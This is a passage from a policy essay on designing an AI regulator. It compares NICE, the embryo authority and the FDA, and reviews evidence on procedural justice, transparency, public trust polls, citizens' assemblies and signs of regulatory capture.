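In *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold* (2025), the drug industry's trade association, the ABPI, complained that the limit had stayed the same for two decades. Many health economists think it is too high. In 2015 Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated that the health service produced an extra QALY for about £13,000 of its ordinary spending. If they were right, £30 million spent on a medicine at £30,000 per QALY provides 1,000 QALYs, while the same money would have provided about 2,300 elsewhere in the health service. Other economists dispute the estimate, but even a figure of £20,000 would mean that funding some new medicines reduces health overall.

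The patients who lose those 2,300 QALYs don't know that they are the ones affected. They wait longer for a scan or see a nurse less often, and no company campaigns for them.

Elected politicians set the limit when it was raised in 2026, and they did so as part of a trade deal with the United States, according to *Prescription Drugs*, a written answer by the health minister Baroness Merron (2026). The deal also removed tariffs on medicines, according to pharmaphorum's *UK pharma policy at a turning point*. NICE said that the elected government should decide the overall level of spending, and that NICE needed a direction from the health secretary before it could adopt the new range. NICE expects the increase to let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year, on top of about 70 now.

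The decision was public, and voters know whom to blame for it. But the government changed the price it puts on health partly to get something else, and it could likewise loosen a risk threshold for AI if a trading partner objected to a strict one. If it had to publish an independent estimate of the effect on safety before any change, it could still make such a deal, but the public would see how much safety the deal was expected to give up.

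### The embryo authority

NICE can compare medicines because they all have health benefits and cost money. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research in the UK, has no common unit for its decisions. People disagree about what an embryo is worth, and no survey or experiment will end that disagreement.

Parliament dealt with this in 1990 by setting some limits itself and leaving a new authority to decide cases within them. Researchers may not keep a human embryo developing in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and the authority can't license an exception. The law also requires the chair, the deputy chair and more than half of the other members to come from outside medicine and embryo research, so the lay members can outvote the experts.

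The arrangement worked fairly well for mitochondrial donation, which prevents some inherited diseases by combining the parents' DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so a mistake could last for generations. The authority asked a scientific panel to review the safety evidence several times from 2011, and consulted the public in 2012. In 2015 Parliament voted to permit the technique, by 382 to 128 in the Commons. In late 2016, after another review, the authority approved cautious use. It licensed one clinic, in Newcastle, and considered each patient separately. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported the births of eight healthy children.

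An AI regulator could copy this sequence, in which scientists assessed the danger, Parliament decided whether to accept it, and a body with a lay majority handled individual cases, but it would need to move faster. Ten years passed between the vote and the report of the births, and some women who might have benefited became too old for treatment. The authority has also disclosed little about the programme. The public learned of the first births in 2023 through a freedom of information request by the Guardian. Patients' privacy was a good reason to withhold details, but a poor one for leaving a newspaper to announce the births.

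Case decisions can also be inconsistent. In 2002 the authority let one family choose an embryo whose tissue would match a sick brother's, but refused another family, the Whitakers, whose son had a different disease. It reasoned that the first family's embryos needed testing for an inherited disease anyway, while the Whitakers' embryos would get no benefit from a test. The Whitakers went to Chicago for treatment, and in 2004 the authority changed its policy. A campaigner took the authority to court for allowing too much, and lost in the House of Lords in 2005. Parliament wrote rules for such cases into law in 2008.

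Experts and lay members handle the first cases, and legislators take over once the moral question is clear. That is a reasonable way for a policy to develop, but it is less satisfactory for the family that comes first. The fixed limits have the opposite problem, because the authority can recommend a change but only Parliament can make it. In 2024 the authority recommended giving researchers 28 days instead of 14.

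### Errors of approval and errors of delay

A drug regulator can approve a medicine that turns out to be harmful, or delay one that turns out to be good. The first mistake is much easier to see. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, the US drug regulator, refused to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. President Kennedy gave her a well-deserved medal, but an official who approves a useful drug six months earlier than expected will probably not get one.

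The AI Now Institute attributes much of the FDA's strength to its power to keep a drug off the market until the agency approves it. That power also makes the agency responsible for delays. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, a six-month delay leads to about 5,000 deaths. These patients die of the disease they already had, so their families rarely blame the regulator. When a drug injures patients, by contrast, the injury is unusual, its cause is known and the patients hire lawyers. Officials who respond to blame will therefore ask for more evidence than the balance of harms justifies.

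Estimates of the harm done by delaying a drug need care, because the drug may have unknown faults. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol also damaged some British patients' eyes so badly that its maker withdrew it from general use in the middle of the decade. American caution may have both led to deaths and prevented injuries.

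The right amount of caution also varies with the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how large a chance of approving an ineffective drug a regulator should accept, given the harm of each kind of mistake. The conventional figure is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, they found that about 25% would be better. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best figure was between 1% and 2%. These results depend on how they valued the harms, which illustrates Rudner's point, but they show that a single standard of proof can be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others.

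People harmed by delay sometimes make themselves visible. In October 1988, more than a thousand AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures over the next few years.

In Britain, the patients who were denied a drug because NICE rejected it were easier to identify than the people who would have been worse off if NICE had approved it. This created pressure to approve too much. From 2010 the government ran a separate fund for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. The fund had spent £1.27 billion by 2016. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues (2017) found that only 18 of the 47 drug uses they examined had trial evidence of longer survival. Regulators and ministers seem to give too much weight to whichever harm has identifiable victims, though for a drug regulator that is usually the harm caused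 by drugs it approves.

### When the harm is rare and catastrophic

For frontier AI, the visible harm may well be delay. A company whose launch is late complains the same day, and its customers and investors can say what they have lost. But a careless approval will probably have no visible consequences while the official responsible is in office, because catastrophes are rare. The usual criticism of drug regulators, that they are too cautious, may therefore not apply to an AI regulator deciding about catastrophic risks. It could still apply when the same regulator assesses a medical chatbot whose mistakes newspapers report.

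Testing also helps much less when the acceptable risk is tiny. If a safeguard resists 300 independent attacks, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million attempts, they would need about three million attacks without a failure, and even those would cover only the kinds of attack they had thought of. When *H* is a million times *B*, the formula limits *p* to about one in a million, and no current test could show that a model meets that limit.

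Taken literally, the formula would then forbid almost every release, because somebody can usually imagine a catastrophe with a probability above one in a million. Rather than apply it mechanically, a regulator could require a plausible account of how the model would cause the disaster, with evidence for at least some of the steps, before giving the possibility much weight. It should also look for catastrophes that releasing the model could help prevent. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help attackers, but keeping it from the people who repair the software could leave hospitals and power stations exposed for longer.

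The best answer is often to change the release so that less depends on an unknown probability. If a model's possible harm is 99 times its benefit, the limit on *p* for a general release is 1%. Supplying the model only to vetted organisations might keep 40% of the benefit while cutting the possible harm to 2% of the original, which would raise the limit to 0.4/(0.4 + 1.98), or about 17%. The regulator could allow this release while it was still unsure about the general one, and learn from how the organisations used the model. A company that wants to publish the weights can't restrict access this way, so its model would have to meet the 1% limit from the start.

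## What makes the public accept an expert body

If a regulator lets a company supply its model only to vetted organisations, the company will probably resent the decision, and so may customers who can't use the model. Whether they accept it depends on whether they see the regulator as legitimate. Researchers have spent half a century studying why people accept decisions they dislike, but very little of that work concerns AI regulators, so most of the evidence has to come from other areas.

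### Evidence from courts and police

The psychologist Tom Tyler is the best-known advocate of procedural justice, the idea that people judge an authority by how it makes decisions as well as by how those decisions affect them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to see these institutions as legitimate, even when the outcome had gone against them.

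On this account, people feel fairly treated when they have a chance to speak and when the authority makes neutral decisions, shows them respect and seems to mean well. An AI company would have a chance to speak if it could present its own tests before the regulator decided. It would see the regulator as neutral if the regulator judged its rivals' models by the same rules.

Much of the later research is about policing. *Policing and procedural justice*, a review of 46 studies, found that people who felt officers treated them fairly also trusted the police more and saw them as more legitimate. But 18 of the studies were about how police forces treat their own staff. The correlation also doesn't show whether fair treatment leads to trust or the reverse, because someone who already trusts the police may see a traffic stop as fair while a neighbour sees the same stop as harassment.

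Experiments deal with that problem better. Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues combined the results of police programmes in *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* (2013) and found that fair treatment improved satisfaction, cooperation and confidence. The effect on legitimacy was positive but not statistically significant.

Instructing police officers to be polite doesn't always seem to improve drivers' opinion of them. In a trial in Queensland, officers at 60 roadside breath-testing operations either followed their usual routine or used a script that explained the test and invited drivers' views. Drivers who heard the script thought somewhat better of the police, although only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford repeated the experiment in Scotland and reported in 2015 that drivers given the new treatment were less satisfied than those stopped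 in the usual way.

In a study of Australian nursing homes, John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai (1994) found that compliance improved more when managers felt inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. AI developers might respond similarly, though they have much more to gain from one lenient inspection than a nursing home manager does.

The larger difficulty is that most people won't experience an AI regulator's procedures directly, the way a driver experiences a roadblock. The regulator will deal face to face with a handful of companies, and nearly everyone else will learn of its decisions from the news, if at all.

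### When people dislike the decision

A series of 28 Swedish experiments tested how onlookers and participants react to policy decisions. In most of them, people said which outcome they wanted and then read about a decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. The researchers varied the outcome and who had decided: citizens in a referendum, elected politicians or expert officials. In nine experiments the decision was real. School classes received about $290 on average and had to give it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party.

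Getting the outcome they wanted affected people's acceptance of a decision about twice as much as the procedure did. Those who lost also tended to call the same process less fair. Most participants were high school students, but the researchers repeated the test with 1,001 randomly selected Swedish adults, using a proposed ban on begging. Among these adults, the choice between a referendum and a council decision had no statistically significant effect on acceptance. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* reports two further experiments with the general population, in which people also considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

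This weakens the hope that a good procedure will reconcile people to an AI regulator's refusals. But a regulator can't give everyone the outcome they want, so it still needs to know which procedure the losers will tolerate best. A procedural effect half as large as the effect of getting the desired outcome would be useful, but it came mainly from holding a referendum, which no regulator can do for each new model.

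Whether experts or elected politicians made the decision rarely affected public acceptance. Moving release decisions from ministers to specialists would therefore probably change acceptance little, so the case for moving them has to be that specialists would make better decisions.

### Does openness help?

Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (2019), tested whether openness about decisions increases trust in three real Dutch regulators, which oversee schools, health care and financial markets. Of the 1,546 participants, a control group read only a general description of one regulator. The others also read that it had given an offender a year to improve and then imposed a penalty. Some of them were told how the regulator had reached its decision, some why, some both and some neither.

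Overall, people who read about the decision trusted the regulator more, but what they had read accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. The effect appeared for the schools and health care regulators, but was too small to distinguish from chance for the financial regulator. The financial regulator is probably the most like an AI regulator, because its work is technical and only 28% of participants had a reasonable idea of what it did.

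The design also makes it hard to attribute the gain to openness. Across the three regulators, people who read only the decision trusted the regulator about as much as people who got a full explanation. Participants generally preferred the penalty to the second chance, so some may simply have been pleased that the regulator had punished somebody. Giving reasons made a distinct difference only for the schools inspectorate, whose decision people found the most difficult.

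Other experiments have been less favourable to openness. Grimmelikhuijsen (2010), in *Transparency of public decision-making*, showed people the minutes of a local council, and those who saw more of them thought the council less competent. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020), in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, tested whether the mere possibility of obtaining government information raises trust, and did not find the expected gain.

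An AI regulator should still publish its reasons, because outsiders need them to catch its mistakes. It should not expect this to make it popular, and it may become less popular if the reasons reveal how uncertain the tests are.

### Does it matter who the members are?

People seem to care who sits on a body as well as how it works. In *The Legitimacy of Representation* (2018), Sveinung Arnesen and Yvette Peters asked Norwegians about decisions by groups with different members. People were more willing to accept a decision from a group that resembled them and knew the subject. An unwelcome decision also reduced their acceptance less when the group resembled them.

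People can be less willing to accept an authority's decisions when they see it as belonging to another camp. *Reactions to Outgroup Authorities' Decisions* reports two experiments in which the expectation of bias played a key part in whether people accepted such an authority's decisions or intended to protest. A panel of former OpenAI staff, or of effective altruists, could therefore lose the acceptance of people outside those groups before it had decided anything. Lay members and a wider mix of specialists might reduce that suspicion, but neither experiment involved AI, so the size of the effect is a guess.

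### Whom people say they trust

Polls consistently show that the public wants somebody to oversee AI, but the results conflict on who it should be, partly because the questions differ.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents. When asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing it, so people could evidently choose more than one answer. Under-45s leaned towards companies and over-55s towards a regulator. The sample is good because it came from a probability-based panel, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*.

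People can think a factory should be responsible for its pollution without trusting the factory, so the second 58% does not show that the public trusts companies. In the same survey, 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful product.

A later poll for the institute found 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. TechRound reports that 84% of respondents in the same poll feared the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. These figures give some support to the case for a regulator that is independent of ministers. But the regulator doesn't exist yet, and public support might fall if it kept a popular model off the market.

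In a YouGov poll about which rules should prevent AI systems from going rogue, 61% of Britons supported stricter government regulation of testing, 42% supported independent audits before release, and about a quarter supported industry self-regulation.

Americans are more suspicious of their government. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About six in ten also lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

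In a poll of more than 1,600 Americans, people trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*. The poll asked whom they trusted more "if you had to pick", according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*. This is compatible with the previous result, because a person can distrust both and still pick one.

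Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) offered more choices in a survey for the think tank RAND, reported in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. In spring 2025, they asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose one of the arrangements offered, more than half preferred either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business.

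Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but people who chose it may equally have considered the options and trusted none of them. The options also left out an independent regulator and a body of scientists. Moreover, operating a system is a different job from regulating it. The survey is therefore better evidence of openness to shared control than of support for any particular regulator.

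#### Differences between countries

In a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, an average of 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the figure at 81% in Singapore, 39% in Great Britain and 31% in the United States, the lowest of the 30 countries. A Pew survey that spring found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively*. The 13-point gap between the American figures shows how much the results depend on the wording and the sample.

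Pew also found that a median of 53% of people across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU has the most comprehensive AI law of the three, which may explain its lead, but people's general opinion of each power probably matters too.

Party loyalty seems to affect whether people accept a regulator. Gottfried and colleagues found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the American government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. This is probably because the president had changed. A regulator that people identify with the president may therefore lose support in one party and gain it in the other at each change of government, however good its tests are.

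### Citizens' assemblies and panels

A citizens' assembly, unlike a poll, lets ordinary people study a question before they answer it. Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they choose a group that matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts, discuss the evidence and write recommendations. The method still favours people who are willing to give up several days, and whoever chooses the experts can influence the result.

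The Citizens' Biometrics Council, which the Ada Lovelace Institute ran in 2020, considered technologies such as facial recognition. Its 50 members asked for stronger laws, an independent oversight body and minimum standards, but no one in government had to reply.

The People's Panel on AI was much smaller, with 11 members chosen by lot. In November 2023, while governments and companies met at Bletchley Park, the panel spent four days at the AI Fringe, a series of public events around the summit. It called for a global AI body that would include citizens and impartial experts alongside governments, and for citizens to have a central place in British decisions. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe* (2023) gives the panel a section next to those for academia, civil society and industry. It says its purpose was to inform discussion, "not to decide any of these issues".

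A small, randomly selected panel can leave out minority views. If one person in 20 holds a view, a random panel of 11 has a 57% chance of including nobody who holds it, compared with 8% for a panel of 50.

Both panels produced general principles, but an AI regulator needs answers to narrower questions. For example, a panel could consider how long a delay people would accept to halve the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon. Specialists would supply the estimates, and the panel would make the value judgement.

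Policymakers also have to take notice of what the public says. An evidence review by the Ada Lovelace Institute reports doubts about whether they are able or willing to use the results of public participation. Ignoring a citizens' panel may be worse than never holding one. *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, by Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere, reports an experiment with 3,102 Belgians in which political support was higher with a panel than without one when the government adopted all of the panel's recommendations, and lower when it didn't.

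President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", but then dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

Belgium's small German-speaking community has a better arrangement. Since 2019 it has had a permanent citizens' council, which sets up citizens' assemblies. Its parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them. An AI regulator could accept the same duty towards a citizens' panel without promising to follow its recommendations. The regulator should publish the question, the list of experts and the deadline for its reply before the panel meets, so that it can't choose them to get the answer it wants.

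### A captured body can look fair

The features that make a procedure seem fair are easy to imitate. A captured regulator can hold hearings and publish long explanations of its decisions, and still do what the largest companies want.

Consulting the public can earn a regulator some goodwill even when it is too late to change the decision. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and set them a target. Some students could comment before the target was set, some only once it was final, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented too late still thought it fairer than those who could not comment did.

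Transparency doesn't reliably lead people to object to an unfair process either. *Linking Decision-Making Procedures to Decision Acceptance and Citizen Voice* (Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2018) reports two survey experiments on whether people would speak out against a decision. People were least inclined to object when the process was both fair and transparent. When the process was unfair, more transparency did not make them more likely to object.

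Published records therefore need readers with the time and skill to use them, such as journalists, academics, rival companies and legislators' staff. The table lists what these readers can check and how a captured body might get around each check.

| Sign | What to look for | How a captured body could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | A reply to the best objection, with evidence that others can examine | Long replies to weak objections |
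| Register of interests | Former employers, shares, grants and job talks, and the decisions each member sat out | Naming an intermediary instead of the original donor |
| Decisions against powerful parties | Refusals or delays that cost a large company money or embarrassed a minister | Many small defeats for companies and none that matter |
| Log of meetings | Time with critics as well as companies before the first draft | Meeting critics after the real decision |
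| Changes between drafts | Who asked for each change, and why the body agreed | Settling the text privately before publishing a draft |

Decisions against powerful parties are the most informative of these signs, because they are the hardest to fake. But a body has no duty to refuse a safe model just to prove its independence. It may also be tougher than its record suggests, since a company that expects a refusal may withdraw its model or fix the fault first. A regulator should therefore publish how many models companies withdrew and how many changes it obtained before release.

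Outsiders can check whether an expert body's mistakes tend to favour companies. If the body is equally likely to err for or against companies, the chance that at least nine of ten errors favour them is about 1%. Such a record would justify an investigation, though it wouldn't prove capture. Because mistaken refusals are harder to discover than mistaken approvals, independent testers would have to re-examine a sample of all refusals and approvals to make the comparison fair.
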